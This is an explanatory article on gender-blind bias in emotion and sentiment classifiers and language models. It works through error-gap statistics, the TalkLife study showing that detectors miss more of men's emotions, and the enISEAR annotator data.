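# Gender-Blind Bias in Language Models: Error Gaps That Arise When Neither Annotators nor Models Are Told Gender

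## How a system that is never told gender can still treat men and women differently

Gender-blind bias is a difference in how accurately a text-processing system handles men and women when neither the system nor the people who labelled its data were told anyone's gender. Researchers have looked for it in software that detects emotions, rates the sentiment of reviews, analyses grammar, screens social media for signs of mental illness and matches biographies to occupations. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) reported unequal error rates under what they called "strictly gender-blind conditions" on a platform whose users tag their own moods.

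Most of these systems are text classifiers, programs that take in a text and return one label from a fixed set, such as "positive", "negative" or "neutral". Some classifiers look up the words of the text in a lexicon, a fixed list of words with emotion or sentiment scores. Others learn from examples. Developers collect texts, attach the right answer to each one (the training label), and run an algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces those answers with as few mistakes as possible. The algorithm usually counts mistakes over the whole collection, regardless of whose texts they occur in.

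Training labels come from people. An annotator, often a paid online worker, reads another person's text and chooses a label for it, called a third-party label. A self-label comes from the author, as when someone tags their own post "lonely" or a hotel reviewer gives three stars. The two labels can differ because the annotator sees only the text.

A large language model is a much bigger system that developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A user can have it classify a text without labelled examples by describing the task in ordinary language and pasting in the text. Smirnov and colleagues gave nine such models an instruction to choose one of three sentiment labels, followed by the post, without mentioning the author's gender.

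Under gender-blind conditions, researchers tell neither the annotators nor the model the writer's gender. Some writers reveal it themselves ("as a mum of two"), so the term describes what the researchers supply, not what a reader could infer. More often, a text contains only implicit cues, which are features of wording or content that are more common in one gender's writing but don't state the writer's gender.

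Whoever audits the system afterwards does need to know gender. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) represents each example as a text, its correct label, and a group attribute such as gender, which may stay hidden while developers train and tune the model. Without that attribute, nobody can sort the model's mistakes by group, so a company that keeps no record of its users' gender cannot tell whether its system has an error gap between men and women. Orgad and Belinkov point out that such records may be expensive or impossible to obtain.

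### Whose gender, and what kind of difference

The author of a text may be the person it describes, as in a post about one's own mood, or someone else, as in a doctor's notes about a patient. An audit can examine either person's gender. The author's gender affects the text through style and vocabulary, while the gender of the person described affects it through what writers tend to mention about men and women. A female doctor writing about a male patient can contribute to this second effect as much as any other writer.

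An error gap is the difference between a system's error rates on texts by or about men and women. It is easy to confuse with a difference in outcomes, meaning how often the system gives a certain label to each group's texts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts by women and 250 of 1,000 posts by men are sad. A perfect detector flags 200 posts by women and 250 by men, so the outcomes differ but there is no error gap. Another detector flags 200 posts from each group, all of them sad. The outcomes match, but the detector has missed a fifth of the sad posts by men and none of those by women.

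Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, make a related distinction between error disparity and outcome disparity. They define outcome disparity against an "ideal distribution" of predictions for each group, which someone has to choose and others may dispute. Measuring an error gap requires reliable true labels but no such ideal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use "equalized odds" for the case where the gap is zero for every true label, meaning that the prediction is statistically independent of the group among people who share the same true label. For a yes-or-no task, this means equal false negative rates (the share of true cases the system misses) and equal false positive rates (the share of non-cases it wrongly flags).

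### Why ignoring gender does not equalise errors

Write $x$ for a text, $y$ for its true label, $g$ for the author's gender and $f$ for the classifier. The system's answer is $f(x)$. Gender does not appear in it, so two identical texts get the same label whoever wrote them. The error rate for gender $g$ on texts with true label $y$ is

$$P(f(x)\neq y \mid y, g)=\sum_{x:\,f(x)\neq y} p(x\mid y,g).$$

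The sum runs over the texts that the classifier gets wrong, which are the same for men and women. But $p(x\mid y,g)$, the probability that a person of gender $g$ writes text $x$ when the true label is $y$, can differ. If men write the misclassified texts more often than women do, men have the higher error rate. The gap is zero if the classifier makes no mistakes, if men and women write alike once the true label is fixed, or if their differences cancel out over the misclassified texts, but leaving $g$ out of $f$ does not guarantee any of these conditions.

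In an invented example, a detector marks a post as sad only when it contains a sad word, such as "crying" or "miserable". Women use such a word in 70% of their sad posts and men in 60%, so the detector misses 30% of the sad posts by women and 40% of those by men. If each group writes 1,000 sad posts, the detector finds 700 by women and 600 by men, and anyone who took these counts at face value would conclude that the women were sadder.

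This can happen even when the text contains very little information about gender. Suppose the two sets of posts differ only in how often the sad word appears, and someone guesses that the author is a woman when the word is there and a man when it is not. With equal numbers of men and women, the guesser is right only 55% of the time, yet the miss rate for men is a third higher than for women. In general, if the best possible guesser is right with probability $a$, the largest possible error gap for that label is $2a-1$, which is the gap in this example.

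Shah and colleagues go further and conclude that every predictive model with errors is "bound to have disparities over human attributes", including models that use no human attributes. That is a little strong for any one attribute, since the error sums for men and women could be equal. But that would be luck, so an auditor should expect some gap and ask about its size and direction. A better classifier does not always remove the gap. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates when the share of true cases differs between groups.

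### Five possible sources of a gap

The formula does not explain why men and women would differ on the texts a classifier gets wrong. At least five explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

One gender may express the same thing less explicitly, as in the invented example. Smirnov and colleagues cite psychological research that gives reason to expect this of men. In that research, women are more emotionally expressive, particularly with positive emotions, and men score higher on measures of difficulty in describing feelings to others. If this is the cause, the gap should appear in every kind of system, including lexicons not derived from labelled posts, and human readers should misread the same texts. More training data from men would help only where their posts contain some weaker signal that a model could learn.

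The same words may also mean different things when different people use them. *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) gives the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses approval from a teenager and disgust from an octogenarian. This example concerns age, but gender could work the same way. In that case, blindness to gender would itself cause errors, because a system that receives only the sentence must give the same answer for both speakers, and one fitted to the more common sense will be wrong about whoever uses the rarer one. These errors would probably cluster around particular expressions and produce the opposite label, whereas inexplicit writing would more often be labeled "neutral".

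Scarcity in the training data is probably the most familiar explanation. Developers train many language tools on newspapers and Wikipedia, and Go and Falenska (2024) point out in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?* that most journalists and Wikipedia editors are men. Hovy and Prabhumoye describe how grammar tools trained on newswire from the 1980s and 1990s, written largely by white, middle-aged, educated men, make more mistakes on the language of people under 35 and of ethnic minorities. If scarcity causes a gender gap, the gap should shrink as developers add texts from the scarce gender, and perhaps reverse if that gender becomes the majority. But *Classification* explains that if the two groups were alike in every way relevant to the task, more data from one would benefit both equally. Scarcity can therefore enlarge the effect of a difference in writing, but it can't create a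 gap without one.

The labels may be less accurate for one gender. An annotator who isn't told who wrote a text is in the same position as the classifier. The formula above applies to both, so reading everyone's texts the same way can produce more mistakes on one gender's texts. Hovy and Prabhumoye trace such errors to a mismatch between the linguistic and social norms of writers and annotators, and cite a study in which annotators mistook innocuous banter from another ethnic group for hate speech. A model then learns the annotators' mistakes as if they were correct answers. If an auditor also treats third-party labels as the truth, the audit can miss a real gap because the labels and the model share the same mistakes. The gap would show up only against self-labels, which is why Smirnov and colleagues distrust the standard published benchmarks, nearly all of which depend on third-party annotators.

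Finally, proxies may carry gender into the decision. A proxy is a word or other feature from which a model can partly infer gender even after the explicit signs are removed. Training rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the label. Hovy and Prabhumoye explain that if all the positive examples happened to come from women, a model could use signs of female authorship as evidence that a text is positive. Shah and colleagues report that in early work on social media and mental health, models meant to tell post-traumatic stress disorder from depression had mainly picked up differences in the users' age and gender. A model that relies on proxies should produce more false positives for the gender that carried the label more often in training and more false negatives for the other. The gap should depend on how the labels are distributed within each gender, even when the numbers of texts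 are equal. Replacing a gendered phrase with a neutral one that means the same thing should also change the output.

Two published frameworks sort bias by the stage of development at which it enters. Shah and colleagues name four origins: selection bias (unrepresentative texts), label bias, semantic bias (unwanted associations in the numerical representations of words) and overamplification, in which the learning process enlarges a small difference. In their example of overamplification, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen in a set of captioned images mention women, but models trained on the set predict women 63% of the time. Hovy and Prabhumoye keep these four and add research design, the choices researchers make about what to study and in which language.

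Scarcity is selection bias, and inaccurate labels are label bias. Proxies belong partly under semantic bias and partly under overamplification. Words with two meanings belong under selection bias when one of the meanings is rare in the training texts. Less explicit expression does not fit any category well, because it would remain even if the texts were representative, the labels were correct and the learning process amplified nothing. This matters for repair because the remedies in both frameworks mostly address a particular stage of development.

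These explanations can operate together, and they can push the gap in opposite directions, so Smirnov and colleagues began with two rival hypotheses. One was that women would face more errors, because training data under-represent them and annotators may misjudge them. The other was that men would face more errors, because they express their feelings less plainly. Error rates can show which group faces more errors but not, by themselves, why. Hardt and colleagues proved that a test using only the true labels, predictions and group memberships cannot distinguish between certain situations with different underlying dependencies. To identify a cause, researchers have to change something, such as the training data or the wording, and see whether the gap changes.

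### Fairness through unawareness

Leaving gender out is also a deliberate policy, known in the research literature as fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) defines a decision system as fair in this sense if its data do not directly include demographics and its predictions make no explicit use of them. Removing names and gender from job applications is the standard example.

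The usual objection to gender-blindness is that other features can carry the same information as gender. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls these "redundant encodings" and describes how they can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised them. *Classification* explains how weak cues add up. Visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's gender by itself, but a browsing history contains many such cues. Suppose each cue follows a bell curve whose average differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation. Guesses based on one cue would be right 54% of the time, and guesses based on a hundred independent cues would be right 84% of the time. A long text easily contains a hundred weak cues, although they overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly. If a classifier used gender and someone then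 deletes the gender column, retraining can produce much the same rule from the remaining features.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports that removing the sensitive attribute somewhat reduced disparities, but did not eliminate them, in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes. Disparities did not change in housing safety, and in a mental health programme for inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average. None of these four tests involved gender in written language, so the results are more relevant to the general practice of removing sensitive attributes than to text classifiers.

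Error gaps can also arise without proxies. The detector in the invented example treats sad words as evidence of sadness, which they are, and it would still miss more of the men's posts if every other trace of gender were removed from the text. Deleting everything that correlates with gender would mean deleting the sad words too, and the detector would stop working. Unawareness guarantees that identical texts are treated equally, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because those depend on how often men and women write each kind of text.

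### How studies find out gender

Every measured gap also depends on how the auditor determined each person's gender. The most direct method is self-report, as on the mood-tagging platform, where users choose "nonbinary", "female" or "male", or enter their own term. Other studies rely on names. Go and Falenska, for example, used a collection of German newspaper sentences for which earlier researchers had derived each author's gender from the grammatical features of the author's name. Orgad and Belinkov used a dataset of online biographies that assigns gender by the pronouns in the text, on the assumption that these reflect how the person identifies. Some researchers use software to infer gender.

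Mistakes in this step distort the gap. If 10% of the texts on each side are randomly assigned to the wrong group, the 30% and 40% miss rates in the invented example become 31% and 39%, shrinking the gap from ten points to eight. Software that infers gender from the writing itself can instead inflate the gap, a problem that self-reported gender avoids. In the extreme case, a program that treated sad words as a sign of a female author would assign every detected post to women and every missed post to men, and the auditor would report a gap of 100 points.

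Nearly all of this research compares only men and women. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 151 dealt with gender. Of those, 138 treated gender as binary, and 114 of these acknowledged this as a limitation, often explaining that the available datasets record nothing else. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, observed that articles increasingly acknowledge that gender is complicated but seldom act on it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) still uses two categories because the official US employment figures it uses for comparison do.

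The mathematics does not require limiting the analysis to two genders, since $g$ can take any number of values. The obstacle is mostly small sample sizes. Smirnov and colleagues left out users who were neither female nor male because there were too few of them for statistical analysis. With 50 sad posts from a group and a true miss rate of 40%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about seven points, which is most of the ten-point gap in the invented example.

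## Emotion detectors that miss more of what men express: the TalkLife study

TalkLife is a social media platform where people write about how they feel, often under a pseudonym, and reply to one another. Anyone who starts a conversation must choose a mood for the post. *Bursts of Activity* (Kushner and Sharma, 2020) reports 59 moods to choose from, including "lonely", "furious" and "excited". Because users label their own moods and give their own gender, an auditor can compare error rates for men and women without using readers to judge the posts or software to guess the writers' gender.

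Smirnov and colleagues obtained 6,633,562 posts by 316,387 users, written between August 2011 and January 2019. The posts carried 64 different mood tags, some of them probably too subtle for a text classifier. The team kept sixteen and sorted them into three negative emotions (sadness, anger and fear) and two positive ones (affection and happiness). For example, "lonely" became sadness and "nervous" became fear. None of the sixteen tags is neutral, so any prediction of "neutral" counts as an error.

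The team kept only posts with these tags by users who had given their gender as female or male, then dropped 26,768 posts with fewer than 5 or more than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people, an average of almost twelve each.

The team preregistered the study, publishing its research design in advance, including the length limits, the levels of analysis and the thresholds for statistical significance. Preregistering makes it harder to run many comparisons and report only the ones that show a gap.

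### Eighteen detectors

Smirnov and colleagues tested six trained classifiers, three lexicons and nine large language models. Most of the trained classifiers are general tools for sentiment or emotion in short texts. Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues (2023) trained one of the classifiers, LEIA, on more than six million posts from Vent, another app whose users tag their own posts with an emotion. Developers usually train such tools on third-party labels instead.

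The lexicons were VADER, the NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon and LIWC-22, all common in social science. VADER combines the scores of the words in a text into one number between −1 and 1. The team counted 0.05 or more as positive, −0.05 or less as negative, and anything between as neutral. A post with no scored words gets a zero, so it counts as neutral.

The nine language models included Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3. They had between 8 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the team ran them on its own machines to protect users' privacy. The team added the models after preregistering the study and treats their results as exploratory.

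These systems use different sets of labels, so the team converted every output to "positive", "negative" or "neutral". This makes the test lenient. A detector that labels an angry post as sad is still scored as correct, because both emotions are negative.

### Valence error, salience error and total error

A detector can make two kinds of mistake in this test. It makes a valence error when it gives the opposite sentiment, such as "positive" for a post tagged "lonely". It makes a salience error when it labels an emotional post "neutral".

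The paper's definition of salience error does not seem to match its example. The paper describes salience error as the proportion of neutral labels that a classifier returns in place of positive or negative self-labels. In the example, a detector labels a third of all negative posts positive and another third neutral. The paper gives this detector a valence error and a salience error of 50% each, and a total error of 66.6%. A plain reading of the definition would give a salience error of 33.3%.

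Let $c$, $o$ and $n$ be the shares of posts for which the detector gives the correct, the opposite and the neutral answer. The example works only with these definitions:

$$\text{valence error}=\frac{o}{c+o},\qquad \text{salience error}=\frac{n}{c+n},\qquad \text{total error}=o+n.$$

Each of the first two rates leaves out the other kind of mistake. If all three shares are one third, both rates are 50%.

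Valence error leaves neutral answers out of the denominator, so it can be higher for one group just because a detector labels more of that group's posts neutral. Suppose that, out of 100 sad posts by women, a detector gets 60 right, labels 10 positive and labels 30 neutral. Out of 100 sad posts by men, it gets 50 right, labels 10 positive and labels 40 neutral. The valence error is 10/70, or 14%, for women and 10/60, or 17%, for men, even though the detector labels 10 sad posts positive in both groups. Two of the detectors, LEIA and SiEBERT, another trained classifier, never output "neutral". For them $n$ is zero and valence error equals total error, so neutral answers can't cause a gap.

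### More errors on men's posts

The team compared valence errors for the nine preregistered systems (the six trained classifiers and three lexicons) at three levels of detail. The error rate was significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of system and sentiment (positive or negative). It was also higher for men in 43 of the 45 combinations of system and emotion, and in 115 of the 144 combinations of system and tag. Women's error rates were not significantly higher in any combination.

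The gender gap in errors persists within most single tags, so it cannot be mainly the result of men using hard-to-detect tags more often. Such a difference in tag use would produce more errors across men's negative posts as a whole, even if the detectors handled each tag equally well for both genders, but it would not produce a gap within a single tag.

All nine language models also had higher valence and salience errors for men. Across the study, the gap was larger for salience errors, so the detectors were especially prone to missing men's emotions altogether. In one contrary result, the NRC lexicon appeared to miss negative emotion more often in women's posts, but the difference did not reach the preregistered threshold.

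The 18, 45 and 144 combinations are not fully independent evidence, because they reuse the same posts and the systems probably make many of the same mistakes. The team also used a chi-squared test, which treats every post as a separate observation, although the average user contributed almost twelve posts and one person's posts tend to resemble each other. Some results that were only just significant might not remain so in a test that accounted for this. The consistent direction of the results is much harder to explain away, because some of the significant ones should have favoured men if there were no real difference in error rates.

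### How much of a difference in mood the gap could imitate

With 1.7 million posts, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. To judge whether the gap matters in practice, Smirnov and colleagues asked how large a false difference in mood it could create. Researchers who track emotion online usually compare two groups or periods by the share of posts that a detector flags.

Suppose men and women express an emotion in the same share $f$ of their posts. The detector misses a share $e$ of these posts when women write them and $e+d$ when men do, so $d$ is the error gap. It finds the emotion in $f(1-e)$ of the women's posts and $f(1-e-d)$ of the men's. The women's figure is higher by the proportion

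$$\hat{k}=\frac{f(1-e)}{f(1-e-d)}-1=\frac{1-e}{1-e-d}-1=\frac{d}{1-e-d}.$$

The team calls $\hat{k}$ the bias attribution factor. The true share $f$ cancels out. With miss rates of 30% for women and 40% for men, the factor is $0.70/0.60-1$, or 16.7%, so women would seem to express the emotion a sixth more often than men even if there were no difference. The same ten-point gap produces a larger factor when miss rates are higher. At 60% for women and 70% for men, the factor rises to 33%.

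The factor was above 10% in 48% of system-tag combinations and reached about 50% at most. Its average across all systems varied widely between tags.

| Emotion | Average bias attribution factor by tag |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Excited 0.237, Happy 0.097 |
| Affection | Supportive 0.138, Caring 0.133, Loving 0.074 |
| Sadness | Lonely 0.155, Sad 0.086 |
| Fear | Anxious 0.124, Nervous 0.121, Worried 0.117, Afraid 0.091, Stressed 0.085 |
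| Anger | Furious 0.166, Angry 0.053, Frustrated 0.041, Annoyed 0.038 |

If women's miss rate were 30%, the figure for "excited" would mean an error gap of about 13 percentage points, and the figure for "annoyed" would mean a gap of less than 3. Whether a word expresses anger or a softer feeling cannot fully explain such differences, because "furious" has the second-highest factor of all, three times that of "angry".

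### When a change in who is posting looks like a change in mood

Smirnov and colleagues warn that a change in how active men and women are relative to each other could be mistaken for a change in emotion. They mention published results whose size might put them at risk of this error, including a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a prime minister in Spain and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

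Suppose 20% of women's posts and 20% of men's posts are sad, and the detector misses 30% of the sad posts by women and 40% of those by men. It then flags 14% of women's posts and 12% of men's. In a week when women write 40% of all posts, the detector flags 12.8% of the total. If women write 60% the next week, it flags 13.2%. Measured sadness has risen by about 3%, although the share of posts that are sad is still 20%.

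That is far below the 16.7% that the bias attribution factor gives for the same error rates, because the factor compares an all-female group with an all-male one, which gives the largest false change that gender composition can produce. Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, found that men had posted 63.9% of the British tweets for which they knew the author's gender. Starting from that mix, women would have to write nearly all the tweets before these error rates produced even a 10% false rise. The danger is greater when researchers compare communities with very different gender mixes, such as a forum for new mothers and one for football fans.

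The formula also leaves out false alarms. The preregistered systems made more valence errors for men on positive posts as well as negative ones, so they mislabeled more of men's positive posts as negative. In a count of negative posts, these false alarms partly offset the men's negative posts that the detector misses. Suppose half of each group's posts are negative. The detector misses 30% of the women's negative posts and 40% of the men's, and it wrongly flags 10% of the women's positive posts and 15% of the men's. It then labels 40% of the women's posts negative and 37.5% of the men's. These errors make the women's rate look less than 7% higher than the men's, compared with 16.7% higher when only the missed posts are considered.

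Researchers who know their users' gender can remove the effect of a changing gender mix. Garcia and colleagues computed each emotion separately for men and women, then averaged the two figures so that each gender had equal weight in every period. In the example above, this gives 13% in both weeks. The average still understates the true 20%, and a comparison of men with women would still be biased. Garcia and colleagues also correlated the number of tweets that named a feeling outright, such as "I am sad", with a weekly survey of mood in Britain. The correlations were similar with and without equal weighting, so the gender mix probably did little to distort those trends.

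### Possible causes

Smirnov and colleagues did not identify a mechanism, and they say so. Their choice of systems nevertheless narrows the possibilities.

Inaccurate third-party labels cannot be the only cause. In a smaller dataset the team examined, human readers also misjudged men's emotions more often than women's, and a classifier could learn such mistakes. But LEIA learned from labels that Vent users gave their own posts, and it still made significantly more errors on men's posts. A shortage of men's posts in the training data may still be a cause, since Aroyehun and colleagues had no way of knowing the gender of Vent's users, and the data may have come mostly from women.

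The lexicons' gender gap is harder to explain by a shortage of men's posts, because VADER and the NRC lexicon rely on people's ratings of words and were not fitted to posts. Their word lists could still suit women's vocabulary better than men's. The gap fits the idea that men express their feelings less explicitly, as does the larger gap in salience errors, because detectors tend to score less explicit writing as neutral.

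An earlier paper, *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task* (Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou, 2022), compared models on gender-balanced samples and found that those trained on women's texts often did better than those trained on men's. For some emotions, the two sets of models showed opposite trends. If women's texts make better training material even in balanced samples, adding more texts by men may not be enough to close a gap. Odbal and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which typically penalises a model for internal signals that reveal gender. It reduced the difference in true positive rates (the share of cases that a model finds) by 0.02 to 0.03 and lowered performance by less than one point. This evidence is weaker than TalkLife's in one respect, because it relies on inferred gender.

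### Do men and women use the tags in the same way?

All of these explanations take the mood tag as the truth about what the author felt. But TalkLife users choose their tags for other people to see, and a tag can carry part of the message. Kushner and Sharma paraphrase a post that said only that the leaves were crunchy that day. No detector could infer the author's chosen mood from those words.

Aroyehun and colleagues found the same problem on Vent when they read 50 posts that LEIA had got wrong. Some were very short, like "going for a coffee", and only the tag showed the feeling. In a few others, the researchers found LEIA's prediction more plausible than the writer's own label. If men are more inclined to rely on the tag to express the feeling, the detectors will make more errors on their posts. The gap would then be real on TalkLife but might shrink on a platform without tags, where men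 would have to put the feeling into the text or leave it out.

Men might also choose tags more carelessly, which would create a gap even if the detectors worked equally well for everyone. A rough calculation shows how careless they would have to be. Suppose a detector that answers only "positive" or "negative" is wrong 30% of the time for both genders, and women's tags are all accurate. If a share $q$ of men's tags has the wrong sentiment, the detector's measured error rate for men is

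$$0.3(1-q)+0.7q=0.3+0.4q.$$

A ten-point gap would require a quarter of men's tags to be positive when the author felt negative, or the reverse, which seems unlikely. A gap as small as the one for "annoyed" would require only about 6% of them to be wrong in this way, which is much easier to believe.

The list of moods also changed during the period. Kushner and Sharma date its latest revision to December 2015, more than four years after the first posts in the data that Smirnov and colleagues used. If the proportions of men and women also changed after the revision, the different lists could explain some of the gap. The published comparisons do not control for a post's year, topic or length, any of which could differ between men and women.

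Experts who read a text don't always favour the author's label. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which expert coders compared the emotions that authors had disclosed with those a language model had predicted. The coders chose the model's answer 97 times and the author's 89 times. This shows that a self-label can differ from the most natural reading of a text, in which case a detector that gives the natural reading will be marked wrong. The coders had only the text to go on, so their choices cannot show that the authors were wrong about their own feelings.

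*Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language* (Zhou and Srivastava, 2024) applied common lexicons, including NRC, to interviews with participants in a simulated team competition that lasted several days. It reports that women tended to express more emotion and varied more in how much they expressed, but it found no evidence of predictive bias by gender. This is consistent with the TalkLife result. Predictive bias usually means that the same score predicts a later outcome differently for two groups, and a lexicon without that bias can still miss more of what one group feels.

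### Larger and newer models

Smirnov and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in January 2026, and nobody appears to have published a replication since. They tested nine models that they could run on their own computers, and did not measure the error gap in the models that most people now use. By late 2026, the strongest systems were far more capable than any of the nine.

Better reading would probably remove some of the errors, but not those on posts whose text contains no trace of the feeling. If men write more of those posts, the gap in the remaining errors could grow in relative terms. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models of an earlier generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 729 posts that 123 American social media users had written and labelled themselves. The models chose from 27 emotions and "neutral",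 and their combined answers averaged 0.40 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right emotions and avoiding wrong ones. Li and colleagues had too few posts from each demographic group to analyse the effect of a single trait such as gender.

Two studies tested newer models, but neither shows whether a current model would miss more of what men write on TalkLife. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant link between gender and predicted emotion for GPT-5 mini, but the captions it used stated the person's gender. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested models on recordings of actors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error differed between male and female actors by 0.011 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and by 0.08 for one version of Qwen 3 Omni. The recordings include the actors' voices, which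 usually reveal gender, and the correct scores came from human raters who may have been biased.

### Is the gap a lower bound?

Smirnov and colleagues suggest that the observed differences are "a lower bound on performance disparities" because neither annotators nor models were told the writers' gender. They cite research in which language models attributed different emotions to male and female personas. The implied argument is that a system with access to gender would add stereotypes to a gap that exists without them.

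This doesn't follow, because knowing an author's gender could also help a system correct for a difference in style. If a flat sentence about a bad day more often signals distress when a man writes it, a detector that knows the author is a man can lower its threshold and miss fewer such posts. Stereotypes could have the opposite effect, and researchers would have to measure which effect is stronger. When Li and colleagues added the author's age, gender and race to their models' instructions, agreement with the authors' labels improved very slightly, and the share of emotions that the models found did not change significantly. They did not report the effect separately for men and women, so the result doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't support the idea that such information makes detection much worse.

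The true gap might also be smaller than the measured one. Careless tagging by men would inflate the measured gap. If men often express an emotion only through the tag and not in the text, the measured gap would also overstate the gap on platforms without tags.

Smirnov and colleagues also expect that errors and bias might be even higher in a finer task, such as telling anger from fear. They are right about the errors, since a detector that gets the sentiment wrong must also get the emotion wrong. But the gap in error rates between men's and women's posts need not grow. Suppose a detector misjudges the sentiment of 30% of women's posts and 40% of men's, and then confuses one negative emotion with another in a further 15% of women's posts and 5% of men's. Both error rates rise to 45%, and the gap disappears.

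## Readers who are not told the author's gender: do human labels carry the gap?

Smirnov and colleagues used enISEAR to check whether detectors could have learned their extra errors on men's posts from annotators. This collection of short English texts records both the emotion behind each text and five readers' guesses at it.

### The enISEAR texts

*Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019) describes how the collection was made. The researchers gave paid online workers in the United Kingdom and Ireland one of seven emotions (anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame) and asked them to complete a sentence such as "I felt shame because..." with an event from their own lives. The workers also reported their gender. The team collected 143 descriptions for each emotion, 1,001 in all. Men wrote 423 and women wrote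 578.

Other workers then read the descriptions without the emotion word and chose which of the same seven emotions the author had most likely felt. Nobody told them the author's gender. Five people labeled each text, for a total of 5,005 labels.

The correct answer is the emotion that the researchers assigned, so the doubts about how men and women choose their TalkLife tags don't apply. But a writer may describe an event that doesn't clearly fit the assigned emotion. One person, asked for an event that had caused shame, wrote "when my daughter was rude to my wife", which could just as well have caused anger.

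All five readers recognised joy in 137 of its 143 descriptions, but shame in only 23. They often mistook shame for guilt and disgust for anger. Joy is the only positive emotion on the list and readers almost never missed it, so in nearly all their errors they probably confused one negative emotion with another. The TalkLife test counted such confusions as correct, so the two datasets measure rather different mistakes.

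### More errors on men's texts

Smirnov and colleagues found that 27.8% of the labels on men's texts were wrong, compared with 23.6% on women's (P = 0.001). The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if men's and women's texts were equally easy to read. When the team gave each text a single label by majority vote, the error rates were 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women (P = 0.047).

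Differences in the emotions men and women wrote about do not explain the gap. Troiano and colleagues published the number of correct labels for each emotion and the number of texts by each gender. If readers had mislabeled each emotion at its average rate, regardless of the author's gender, they would have been wrong on 24.9% of the labels for men's texts and 25.7% for women's. The mix of emotions should therefore have produced slightly more errors on women's texts, the opposite of the observed gap.

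A German collection made in the same way gives a rough check on the English result. Men wrote 783 of its 1,001 texts, so if men's texts were generally harder to read, the German collection should have a higher error rate than the English one. Its rate is slightly lower, at 24.1% compared with 25.3%. The languages and readers differ, so the comparison doesn't refute the English result, but it is a good reason to split the German errors by gender too.

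### Why five labels on one text are not independent

The test that gave P = 0.001 treats the 5,005 labels as independent, but people who read the same confusing sentence tend to mislabel it together. If the labels were independent and each had the average 75% chance of being right, all five readers would be right on about 232 texts and all five wrong on one. In the published counts, all five were right on 499 texts and all five were wrong on 74.

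Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If $m$ people read each text, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two readers' errors on the same text, the variance of the measured error rate is larger than it would be for independent labels by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

The counts for enISEAR imply a $\rho$ of about 0.45. With five readers the factor is 2.8, so the 5,005 labels contain about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. The first P value then rises from 0.001 to about 0.04, close to the P value for the majority labels.

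This evidence is fairly weak. If the majority had been right about one or two more of the men's texts, the second P value would have been above the usual threshold of 0.05. The uncertainty is greater if some people wrote several descriptions, because one unclear writer could then account for several errors. The result is more persuasive alongside the TalkLife study, which found a gap in the same direction with far more data.

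### Missing information or a shared misreading?

If the gap is real, men's descriptions may contain less information about the emotion, in which case no reader could do much better. Readers may also, or instead, share expectations about how people express each emotion that fit women's writing better than men's.

Carelessness by individual readers is a less likely cause of the gap, because voting should cancel out most random mistakes. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) describes individual readers' perceptions as noisy and reports that pooling them partly reduces the difference between readers and authors. In enISEAR, voting reduced the error rate by 4.4 points for men and 5.4 points for women, so the gap grew slightly. Voting cannot show whether the gap comes from missing information or a shared norm, because either could lead readers to make the same mistakes.

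Li and colleagues had six people read each social media post in their study. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed in at least two of these. On average, the similar readers found 39% of the emotions that authors had reported, and the others found 35%. At least some of the posts therefore contained information that the less similar readers missed. But the similar readers shared all three traits, so their advantage may have little to do with gender.

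Judging by the enISEAR figures, a benchmark built on readers' labels can hide an error gap of about five percentage points between men's and women's texts. A model that reproduced the majority label for every enISEAR text would make no errors when scored against those labels, but scored against the emotion each text's author wrote about, it would be wrong on 23.4% of men's texts and 18.2% of women's.

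Real models also score higher when readers label the text. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that a model's F1 score was 35.9% higher against readers' labels than against the labels that users of the Vent app had given their own posts. The researchers did not know the users' gender, so they could not test whether readers' labels inflated the model's score more on men's posts.

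### Guessing the author's gender from the text

Withholding an author's gender does not stop readers from guessing it. Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, gave three volunteers the text of 300 Amazon reviews, without user names or product details. The volunteers judged whether each author was definitely male, probably male, probably female or definitely female. For 245 reviews there was a majority answer, and it named the right gender in 204 cases, or 83%. (The researchers had taken the authors' gender from their user names.)

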